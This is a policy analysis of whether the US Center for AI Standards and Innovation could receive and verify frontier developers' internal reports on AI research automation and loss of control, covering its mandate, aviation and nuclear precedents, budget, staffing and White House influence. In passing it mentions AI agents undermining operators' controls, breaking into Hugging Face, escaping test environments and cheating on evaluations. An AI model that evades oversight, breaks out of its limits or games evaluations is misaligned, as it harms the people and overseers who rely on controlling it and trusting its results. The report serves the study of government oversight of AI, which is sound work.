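CAISI's published task list mentions neither AI R&D automation nor loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators' wishes when they can't stop it), which would be two of the main subjects of an internal research report. Officials could choose to read some of the list's six tasks broadly enough to cover these subjects, but other tasks give them reasons not to.

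### What the six tasks cover

CAISI's first task is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Reports on loss of control fit this task reasonably well, since CAISI helped publish the October practices for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls. Reports on research automation fit less well, because a company could have excellent security even if agents run most of its experiments.

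CAISI's second task covers its voluntary agreements and its testing, which focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks. A tester can demonstrate that danger directly by checking whether a model's attack code works. Loss of control arguably became demonstrable in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The danger from automated research is harder to demonstrate in advance. A test can show that a model is good at machine-learning research, but an outside tester can't reproduce the effects of thousands of copies doing that research for months. If officials wait for a demonstration, they might get the warning too late to act on it.

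NIST's list of the center's tasks includes assessing American and adversary systems and "the state of international SI competition". This is the best textual basis for collecting figures on research automation, because the speed of American companies' research plainly affects that competition. But an analyst could assess who is ahead without asking who was supervising the research.

Another task is to look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Methods that catch a Chinese model behaving covertly should also help catch an American model deceiving its own developer, but the task as worded covers only adversaries' systems.

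The fifth task, coordinating with other agencies, could cover both subjects. The last task, representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies, is the most awkward. Companies may also report privately on internal deployment under the European Union's code of practice, so CAISI could end up asking for such reports itself while telling the EU that they are a burden. It might be able to reconcile the two, for example by arguing that one report to the home government is enough. But a developer that disliked CAISI's questions could still use CAISI's own arguments against it.

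### Lutnick's explanation

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) explained the new mandate. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while ensuring that the systems met national security standards.

The next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory", because standards would no longer limit innovators but CAISI would still ensure that their systems met some standards. The charitable reading is that Lutnick was rejecting the Biden administration's standards while keeping those that protect national security. Whether CAISI should care about automated research would then depend on whether the secretary considers it a national security matter.

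The phrase "evaluate and enhance" is a bigger problem for a recipient of risk reports. It makes the same office responsible for judging the industry's products and helping the industry produce more, but a report on automated research could show that the industry is moving too fast.

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie put it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But in July 2025 Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability". Such a pivot matters more for internal research reports, because they are largely meant to warn of risks that haven't yet appeared in a product. The task list also predates the attack on Hugging Face and METR's findings at Anthropic by more than a year.

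The Institute for Progress apparently thinks the existing mandate is broad enough for at least some of this work. It recommends that CAISI write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI, and addresses the recommendation to CAISI rather than Congress. The guidelines would cover the level of risk at which automated research becomes unacceptable, how much human oversight it needs, and how companies should divide resources between making models more capable and keeping them under control. CAISI could probably publish these as voluntary guidance under its first task. It would then have a reason to ask companies for their current figures, since it can't set a sensible threshold without them.

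### Would companies be more candid with CAISI?

One argument for giving the reports to a standards body is that automation metrics badly need standards. NIST sells samples with certified properties, which laboratories use to check their instruments. CAISI could similarly ask every developer to run its own rating system on the same few hundred anonymized work records, which experts had already rated. Suppose Anthropic's system found that AI led the work in 30% of the records and OpenAI's found 50%. CAISI would then know that some of the difference between the companies' headline figures came from their rating systems. CAISI's staff already work on related problems, and the center's research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

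Companies may also be more candid with an office that can't fine them. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots has tested this idea for fifty years. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident to United's new internal reporting program, and United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines. NASA's *ASRS* traces the idea of a national reporting system to this failure. Similarly, an AI company whose agents escape from a test environment can warn its own engineers without warning its competitors, who may then make the same mistake.

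The FAA started a reporting program in April 1975 and by August had signed an agreement for NASA to run it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), having NASA handle the raw reports would protect people's anonymity and so bring in more information. NASA says more directly that the FAA recognized its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting a system it ran.

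To protect reporters, NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the slip with the reporter's name and keeps no copy. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement. These protections don't cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver of penalties applies only if the pilot files within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* gives a total of over 2 million reports since 1976. That is good evidence that people will report to a technical body with no power to punish them, although the waiver also encourages them to report.

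CAISI also has no power to punish anyone, but it is less separate from a regulator than NASA is. NASA and the FAA are in different parts of the government, whereas CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security both answer to the commerce secretary. The Department of Commerce said in 2025 that CAISI would regularly collaborate with the bureau. Transformer found little sign that CAISI's tests influenced the department's export controls on Anthropic's models, but a developer deciding how candid to be can't assume that what it tells CAISI will have no influence on such controls.

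A rule against using voluntary reports for enforcement would help, and it should probably name CAISI as the recipient. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that legislation strengthened trust in the aviation reporting system by specifying NASA as the recipient rather than a "third party".

CAISI couldn't copy the anonymity, however. Pilots file a great many reports, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a report that mentioned 30,000 agents on an internal platform would identify Anthropic. Pilots also write to NASA themselves, while managers and lawyers would review a company's report to CAISI. NASA warns that when airlines run their own reporting systems, fear of liability can distort investigations, and the airline may be tempted to suppress information that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A developer's report about itself would have the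 same weaknesses. CAISI could get closer to the aviation model by also accepting confidential reports from individual engineers.

NASA also cautions that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of events. They are useful for explaining why something went wrong, but not for estimating how often it does. The aviation system is therefore decent evidence that CAISI could collect candid accounts of incidents, but weak evidence that it could collect reliable automation figures voluntarily, because an official needs those figures from every developer.

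### Would CAISI discount bad news?

The history of nuclear power is less encouraging. In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for encouraging a private nuclear industry and for protecting the public from its hazards, while the commission continued to develop weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". He was the historian of the agency that later took over the commission's safety work.

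The urgency came largely from a fear of losing a technological race, especially to the Soviet Union. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation killing the technology at birth. The commission still wanted to prevent accidents, partly because one could destroy the industry.

The commission's priorities showed in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert advisers reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor.

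The commission also used confidentiality to limit who saw the warning. It refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. The committee knew about the report because a worried commissioner had described it to its chairman.

Something similar happened in 1970 and 1971, when the commission ran small-scale tests of emergency cooling. About 90% of the emergency coolant flowed out of the simulated break without reaching the reactor core. The test equipment differed in important ways from a real reactor, so the result didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the commission tried to keep the result from the public and withheld information from the oversight committee. At the time, the commission was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor, and it had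 already diverted money from safety research to that program.

Walker credits the agency with 20 years of conscientious regulation, and thinks the commissioners considered industrial growth more immediate than safety, not more important. CAISI's staff could easily make the same mistake in good faith, because their superiors ask about the American lead over China every week, while a loss of control during automated research may never happen.

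Before Congress tried separating safety regulation from the commission, it tried making the commission more open. In 1957 it required the commission to publish its advisers' reports on license applications and hold public hearings. A study by the oversight committee's staff had advised against creating a separate safety agency, mainly because it would be hard to recruit good people for purely regulatory work. But the publication rule didn't cover experimental results, so it didn't stop the commission from concealing the cooling tests. If CAISI had to publish its conclusions about internal research, the requirement would need to cover tests and analyses that CAISI would rather not mention.

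Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. *Public Law 93-438* (1974) declares that separating the commission's regulatory functions from its others is in the public interest, and a White House file at the Ford Library calls the separation "a reform long sought by many groups". Safety was one motive, but Nixon had also asked for a new agency after the oil embargo, partly to get nuclear plants licensed faster.

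The comparison with CAISI is imperfect, most obviously because the commission licensed reactors and CAISI has no licensing power. A biased CAISI would do its damage less visibly, by reading a report too generously or failing to pass it on. AI companies also need less encouragement than the utilities of the 1950s, which doubted that nuclear power would pay, so CAISI has less reason to fear that bad news would kill the industry. But CAISI is worse placed in that it has no legal duty to protect public health and safety. The commission had such a duty, and Congress could hold the commission to it.

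The risk also depends on how CAISI gets the reports. If the law required companies to send them only to CAISI, it could fail to act on a warning and few people would know. If the Bureau of Industry and Security collected the reports and CAISI only analyzed them, a second office would have the originals and could notice an overly optimistic analysis.

Some proposals for strengthening CAISI would make these problems worse. The Institute for Progress wants it to have contracts with frontier developers, including subsidies for their safety teams' computing power, and to inform export controls on AI products. Both ideas have merits, but the subsidies would give CAISI a stake in the companies' projects, as the Atomic Energy Commission had in its reactors. Advising on export controls would make companies more cautious about what they told CAISI.

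### Which department should CAISI belong to?

The Institute for Progress proposes keeping CAISI in the Commerce Department and having the president make the department the government's lead on frontier AI. Within the department, CAISI could draw on NIST's laboratories, the semiconductor experts in the CHIPS Program Office, the export-control staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the International Trade Administration's analysts of the AI industry. They could help CAISI assess internal research reports. For example, if a company reported that AI had designed a more efficient chip, a semiconductor expert could judge whether the claim was plausible.

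The obvious objection is that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose primary mission, as quoted by Transformer, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". That could sometimes conflict with safety. Two people familiar with discussions in the House Science Committee told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Commerce also isn't currently the lead agency. June's executive order gave the main tasks on frontier models to other agencies, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists no Commerce official among the task force's leaders.

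The Department of Energy is the most plausible alternative home for CAISI. Transformer mentions its national security resources, and it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have experience storing secrets and testing dangerous technology. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which gives it a stake in their success, and it absorbed the non-regulatory half of the Atomic Energy Commission (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Moving CAISI there might make the reports more secure without doing much about the conflict of interest.

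The Department of War would bring expertise in military uses of AI and, through the NSA, in computer security. However, it would probably be most interested in what the models could do for the armed forces, and companies might hesitate to describe their failures to a potential customer. The State Department has diplomats who could use the reports in talks with China or other governments about slowing automated research. But it lacks a comparable technical base, so CAISI would have to bring nearly all the necessary expertise with it.

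Independence now offers an agency less protection than it did in 1974, which weakens the case for following the nuclear example and creating a fully independent one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened such agencies, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to fire their leaders. It proposes instead that a federal clearinghouse accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies, with voluntary industry fees funding the system. Developers could then no longer choose a friendly auditor, but the government would still need somewhere to compare the auditors' findings across companies.

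Transformer doesn't expect CAISI to leave NIST soon, though one bill would order a study of the question. A move would take time, and the center could lose staff. The commerce secretary could act sooner by adding AI R&D automation and loss of control in American systems to the center's task list, and by dropping the instruction to oppose foreign regulation. The secretary could make both changes without Congress, but the next secretary could reverse them.

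## Does CAISI have the staff and money to use the reports?

CAISI could probably read quarterly reports from five developers with its current staff, but it couldn't verify them all without giving up about half of its other work. It has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. Sources disagree on whether its annual budget is about $10 million or about $15 million.

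### Which budget figure is right?

The Associated Press gave the lower figure in November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, and Transformer gave the higher one in July. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly pays for updating agencies' computer systems. Transformer added half of the loan, $5 million, to the appropriation, and the Associated Press apparently left the loan out.

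The lower figure is now the better estimate, because the two-year loan ended between the two articles. Unless CAISI has some of that money left or Congress has given it more for fiscal 2027, its income has fallen by a third. Even in July, the $15 million slightly overstated what CAISI could spend on its whole mission. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that the fund lent the money for a narrower purpose, mostly to test models for dangerous capabilities and help federal agencies adopt AI securely. A study of how companies automate their research might not have qualified for the loan.

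The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP gives the request as $27 million. Inflation seems to account for the difference, since NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a program increase of $16.053 million and an inflation adjustment of $0.947 million, which add up to the full $17 million increase.

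The submission also asks for 34 new positions, equivalent to 25 full-time staff in the first year. If they all went to CAISI, as the money would, its staff would roughly double. The 93 existing positions and $56 million that the same document lists for AI cover all of NIST's AI work. However, Congress was still working on the 2027 budget in June, and the Associated Press was still reporting $10 million in November, so the increase had probably not arrived by then.

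### How far behind the British institute is it?

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two budget ratios differ almost entirely because they start from different figures for CAISI's budget, $10 million and $15 million. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. Rounding or exchange rates could easily account for the remaining difference.

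The America First Policy Institute gives a third ratio, more than ten to one, by comparing the total each government has committed since its institute began. Britain has committed over $330 million to its institute, and the United States has committed $30 million to CAISI. These totals are a poor measure of what either institute can do in a year. But the United States has also committed less than Singapore ($39 million) and Canada ($36 million) have to their institutes, even though the five developers with CAISI agreements are American or belong to American companies.

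The British institute's lead over CAISI is larger in funding than in staff, so it has more to spend per employee, possibly almost twice as much. The extra money matters more for testing, which uses a lot of expensive computing power, than for reading reports, where the main expense is paying the people who read them.

A US budget for AI evaluation closer to Britain's in dollars would be easier to defend than one that matches Britain's share of government spending, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. IFP calculates that matching Britain's share would cost the United States $850 million a year.

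### Who works there, and who has left?

By most accounts, CAISI's staff are good. The America First Policy Institute describes most of them as computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning experts who have worked at frontier AI companies, universities and startups. In July, Transformer singled out Paul Christiano, then CAISI's head of AI safety, who had previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Someone with his background could tell whether a company's explanation for a sudden speed-up was plausible, which few officials elsewhere could do.

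It isn't publicly confirmed that Christiano is still at the center. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had "experienced departures", but described only those of two directors. CNA didn't name the three senior officials due to move to the White House. Christiano may have left, may be one of those three, or may still be in the same job. Moving three people out of an office of 20 to 30 would remove 10% to 15% of the staff, and probably a much larger share of the experience.

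The two directors who left in 2026 also had useful backgrounds. Collin Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Chris Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Burns would have known how at least one developer organizes its research.

Even fully staffed, CAISI might lack some of the skills needed to use the reports. Its staff mostly test what models can do, whereas checking a claim that agents designed 40% of a company's experiments is closer to auditing. Machine-learning experts can learn to audit, but CAISI would do better to hire a few people who have done it before.

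### Why is it hard to hire more?

The most obvious obstacle is pay. According to the America First Policy Institute, the top salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and total pay including bonuses was capped at $250,600. The institute puts the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000. An engineer earning the median would usually lose at least half their income by joining CAISI, and a leading researcher would lose far more.

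New officials also generally have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The rule is right for this job, since nobody who owns OpenAI shares should be reading Anthropic's confidential plans. But it most burdens people who have recently worked at a frontier developer, and they are the people best able to understand the reports.

Slow hiring is a smaller problem than it used to be. Federal managers normally have to rank candidates under rigid rules, but the government's personnel office has let agencies skip most of these rules for technical AI jobs through 2028. The America First Policy Institute thinks attracting suitable people is now harder than selecting them.

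To get around the pay limits, IFP suggests using NIST's existing authority to pay senior scientists above the usual cap. The personnel office can also approve "critical position pay" for certain jobs. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay "critical technical experts" more than the normal limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a narrower bill, would cap the number of such experts CAISI could hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number wasn't yet clear.

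CAISI could also use temporary staff. The US Tech Force, a federal program that started in December 2025, places technologists in agencies for one or two years. Over 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month, which suggests many people would accept a government salary for a while. But an analyst who left after two years would have seen up to eight quarterly reports from each developer, and might go to work for one of those developers.

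The America First Policy Institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. It wants the Department of War to try this first, and the reserve might work well there. But it would be a bad way to staff an office that reads companies' confidential reports, because a reservist could read a competitor's report and be back at their own company a week later. Secondments from universities, which federal law already allows, would be safer as long as the academics weren't also consulting for a developer.

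### How much work would the reports be?

The following estimate is illustrative. Nobody has published a workload for this job, and the assumptions used here could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

If five developers each filed a report every quarter, CAISI would receive 20 reports a year. If two analysts spent three weeks on each, reading it, comparing it with earlier reports and sending the company questions, the work would take 120 person-weeks a year. If four analysts instead spent six weeks verifying each report through interviews and internal records, it would take 480. A full-time employee works about 46 weeks a year after holidays, leave and training, so CAISI would need about 2.6 full-time staff to review the reports or 10.4 to verify them.

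Verifying each report might well take the 24 person-weeks assumed here, since METR spent about 27 person-weeks on Anthropic.

Urgent incidents are harder to plan for. Six serious incidents a year, each occupying five people for three weeks, would add 90 person-weeks of work, or about two full-time staff. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other overhead.

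| Approach | Person-weeks for reports | Full-time staff for reports | Full-time staff including incidents | Annual cost including incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every report | 120 | 2.6 | 4.6 | $1.6 million |
| Verify one report a quarter and read the rest | 192 | 4.2 | 6.1 | $2.1 million |
| Verify every report | 480 | 10.4 | 12.4 | $4.3 million |

Reading every report and responding to incidents would take roughly 15% to 23% of CAISI's current staff. Verifying every report would take 41% to 62%. CAISI would then have to cut back on its model evaluations, its standards work or its help to other agencies. The America First Policy Institute says CAISI already has "more missions than people".

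The middle option looks like the best value. Each quarter, CAISI would verify one developer's report and read the others, without announcing in advance which one it would verify. Each developer would get a thorough check about every 15 months on average. This would cost about half as much as checking everything and would still give CAISI a fair chance of catching a company that exaggerated or left things out. It would work better if reporting were required by law, since a company that volunteered its report could refuse the check.

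The averages in the table are also based on work arriving evenly, which might not happen. If all five reports came in on the same day, 2.6 analysts would need most of the quarter to read them, and the last report would be nearly three months old by the time they finished. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, a lot could have changed by then. CAISI could avoid this at no cost by giving the companies different deadlines.

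CAISI can't schedule incidents, however, so it could have enough staff on average and still be overwhelmed in a bad month. An incident that needed five people would occupy between a sixth and a quarter of its staff, who would have to drop their other work. If two developers had an incident in the same week, CAISI might need ten people at once, and the other reports would wait.

The workload also depends on which role CAISI plays. If only two companies volunteered reports, reading them would take about one full-time employee and verifying them about four, but CAISI would know nothing about the other three companies. If another office collected the reports, it could chase late filings and return incomplete ones. That would save CAISI some administration, but CAISI would still have to do the analysis, which is most of the work in the table.

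AI could do some of the reading, such as comparing a new report with the last one and flagging that the company had changed its definition of an experiment. But CAISI couldn't send one developer's report to a model running on another developer's servers without a carefully written contract, so it might need to run the model on its own computers. People would still have to conduct the interviews and decide whether they believed the answers.

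### How much money have people proposed?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends $84 million a year for CAISI, which it thinks would cover everything assigned to the center in the administration's AI Action Plan. In August, IFP put the staff needed for this work at 184 people. At about $350,000 each, they would cost roughly $65 million. IFP adds 10% for other overhead, and then 10% of the new total for contractors and grants and 8% for computing power, which brings it to about $84 million.

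The weakest part of the calculation is the flat cost per person, which IFP says is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The two errors partly cancel, but if CAISI had to compete for people like Christiano, the real cost would probably be higher.

None of IFP's four categories of work explicitly includes reading companies' reports on their own research. In its August report, IFP therefore calls $84 million and 184 staff a minimum, and says that planning and managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. Reading the reports is only a small part of that response. On the estimate above, even verifying every report would cost about 5% of the $84 million.

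IFP also estimated that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year, which is close to the administration's request for 2027. That office would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but it couldn't do many of its secondary tasks and would have little capacity to work with industry. It could afford analysts for the reports, but hiring them would leave less money for work that IFP already expects it to neglect.

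The America First Policy Institute recommends $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI. Under its plan, CAISI would receive voluntary, confidential reports from companies on the future of AI development and send senior national security officials a quarterly analysis. The amount is similar to IFP's, which is encouraging because the two organizations have different politics and CAISI has already been through a change of president. But they agree more on the amount than on the purpose, since the America First Policy Institute mainly wants CAISI to help American industry win.

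The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029, or $100 million a year. The draft would also have CAISI license private auditors, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the $84 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032.

The bill's sponsors chose the lower amount even though they didn't think it was enough. When the House Science Committee considered the bill on June 25, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

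Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorization says what an agency may do and how much Congress may give it, and a separate appropriation provides the money. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is currently $20 million for CAISI. The bill therefore authorizes the full $20 million. Transformer's sources say the rule stopped larger amounts before anyone formally introduced them, while Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it. In both accounts, the committee never voted on $100 million.

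The ceiling is $8 million below what the administration requested for 2027, so it doesn't reflect the White House's view of what CAISI needs. The Appropriations Committee could raise it, and a House rule doesn't bind the Senate. Passing the bill also wouldn't guarantee the $20 million, because Congress can appropriate less than it authorizes.

CAISI could get some money without a new law. NIST's leaders have considerable freedom to move funds between programs. Its laboratories received $844 million in 2026, and 2% of that would be about $17 million, as much as the requested increase. But the House's draft budget for 2027 would cut laboratory funding by 14%, so the money would come from programs that were already shrinking. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to do evaluations for them, but this would take up the time of the same scarce staff.

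IFP also supports a NIST foundation, which would let companies and philanthropies pay for fellowships and joint projects. Frontier developers shouldn't be able to use the foundation to fund the people who read their reports.

Even the smallest of these proposals, which would raise CAISI's annual budget from $10 million to $20 million, would provide more than twice the $4.3 million it might cost to verify all the reports and respond to incidents. But CAISI would be under pressure to spend the extra money on testing, because other agencies are already asking for that. If Congress wants someone to check the reports, it should set aside money for a dedicated team and let CAISI offer salaries high enough to staff it.

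## How independent is CAISI of the White House?

CAISI has no legal protection from the White House, and in 2026 it also lost much of the separation that had given it some independence in practice. The White House removed one director, reportedly gained a share in running the center, and reportedly had some CAISI staff report to it. There is no public evidence that officials have changed any of CAISI's findings. A company deciding how much to tell CAISI therefore has to guess what officials might do, and accounts of several of the events it would use to make that guess rely on unnamed sources.

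### From April to November

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove him four days later, and AP reports that he lost the job within days. The removal is well established, but the motive is less certain. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in conflict with the company. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

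Burns's past work for Anthropic, whose models he would have tested as director, was a legitimate concern, but the Commerce Department could have kept him out of decisions about the company. The administration's hostility to Anthropic also makes it harder to believe that he lost the job over a conflict of interest. Either way, CAISI's staff saw that someone could lose the top job because of a past employer.

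Chris Fall, who had spent three years in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took over the same month. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his resignation became public on July 20, about three months after he started. The administration gave no reason. He left within weeks of a dispute over Anthropic's newest models, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November. A permanent director would be just as easy to fire, but would not also have to run the rest of NIST.

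The White House may have begun sharing control of CAISI long before Fall left. On October 12, the news website The Information, citing an unnamed senior Commerce official, reported that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation would then date to about April, the month Burns was removed. CNA carried a Reuters summary of the story.

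An unnamed White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

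AP's November 8 story relies on two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. They said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report *informally* to a White House office, which is looser than the October plan. The two stories could describe successive stages of one arrangement, or the plan to move people could have been scaled back to something less definite. The accounts are probably independent, since The Information relied on serving officials and AP on former ones, so it is likely that some of CAISI's leaders now answer to the White House in some way. It is much less clear how many do, or on which subjects. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the center.

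An informal arrangement can be worse than a formal one, because staff have two sets of superiors and no rule about which prevails. Suppose Raman tells an analyst to keep a company's report within CAISI, and the next day Kratsios's office asks for a copy. Most people in the analyst's position would send it, because they know what happened to Burns and few laws would clearly forbid it.

### What did CAISI stop publishing?

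Transformer reported that in June the administration halted publication of the center's model assessments. It did not say that the halt covered other research, give a reason, or name the official responsible. AP's later statement that the center has stopped publishing its research is too broad.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 can help date the halt. NDTV listed it among CAISI's published work when covering Fall's resignation, so CAISI must have published it between the model's release on June 16 and late July. It may have been the last assessment published before the halt, or the halt may not have applied to every assessment.

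The research post on the same website about agents that cheat on evaluations is weaker evidence that publication continued. It uses "AI", but federal agencies have had to write "SI" since September 29, so the center most likely wrote the post before then and could easily have written it before the halt.

CAISI continued to publish guidance. It and two partner agencies released the ten practices for AI incidents on October 16, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The last practice asks companies to share incident details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. CAISI was thus recommending that companies be more open than the administration apparently allowed CAISI to be. CAISI also continued testing at least until July, when two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was evaluating frontier models as it always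 had.

CAISI, then, probably stopped publishing findings about particular models. Kimi K3 supports this inference. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the model on July 17, and it outperformed the best American models on some tasks. CAISI had already assessed two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was the obvious next subject. Yet in late November the news section of the center's page still featured GLM-5.2. Short staffing could explain the delay, but four months is a long time for a model that had shocked Silicon Valley.

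According to AP, Congress started asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. AP mentions no answer from the administration.

The halt is hard to explain as a way of protecting American companies' secrets, at least for assessments like these two, because both models are open-weight and CAISI could test them without confidential information from their developers. The reason may have been security, since a detailed assessment shows a foreign developer what American testers look for. It may also have been political, since by July officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese models, and a published assessment would have given one side an argument. Both explanations are guesses, but an administration that withholds CAISI's findings about Chinese models could withhold its findings about an American company at least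 as easily, and would have a better excuse.

In May, the Commerce Department removed its web page on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. This is less serious, and the testing seems to have continued, but the removal made it harder for outsiders to compare what CAISI does with what the department had announced.

### Who decided about Mythos and Fable?

Straight Arrow News reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic stop offering its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign users. Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns.

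CAISI should have been central to this decision because the government needed to know what the models could do and whether Anthropic's changes made them safer. CAISI had apparently tested at least one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among people the president listened to, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, seems to have had less influence.

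The officials who weighed in at the start included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, and three White House aides, according to a Politico list relayed by Transformer. Nobody from CAISI is on the list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

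Financial Express, also citing Politico, describes a larger role for Fall, as the leader of the discussions with Anthropic's senior executives about restoring access. The two accounts are consistent if CAISI helped work out how to lift the controls and others decided whether to impose and lift them. In that case, CAISI may have made a real but late contribution, with its tests shaping what Anthropic had to fix.

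Cairncross's presence complicates the case for moving CAISI closer to the White House. If The Information's story is right, he had been invited to help manage CAISI about two months before the controls, so he had every reason to know its findings when he took part in the first discussions. The findings still seem to have had little effect. Perhaps he presented them and the others gave more weight to diplomacy or business, or perhaps he never took up Lutnick's invitation. But a reporting line to the White House evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone there will listen to CAISI.

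As in the Anthropic case, CAISI was peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies, and neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV notes that it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. The omission is especially relevant because Gold Eagle's work, collecting sensitive technical reports from several sources, is close to what CAISI would do with internal research reports.

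Even if Anthropic had reported to CAISI in May exactly what its models were doing inside the company and which safeguards were in place, the officials who imposed the controls in June might, on this evidence, never have read the report. The company would then have taken the risk of disclosure and got no protection from it.

### What does the Super Intelligence Force do?

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes the announcement, in which Trump wrote that they report directly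 to him and to Wiles.

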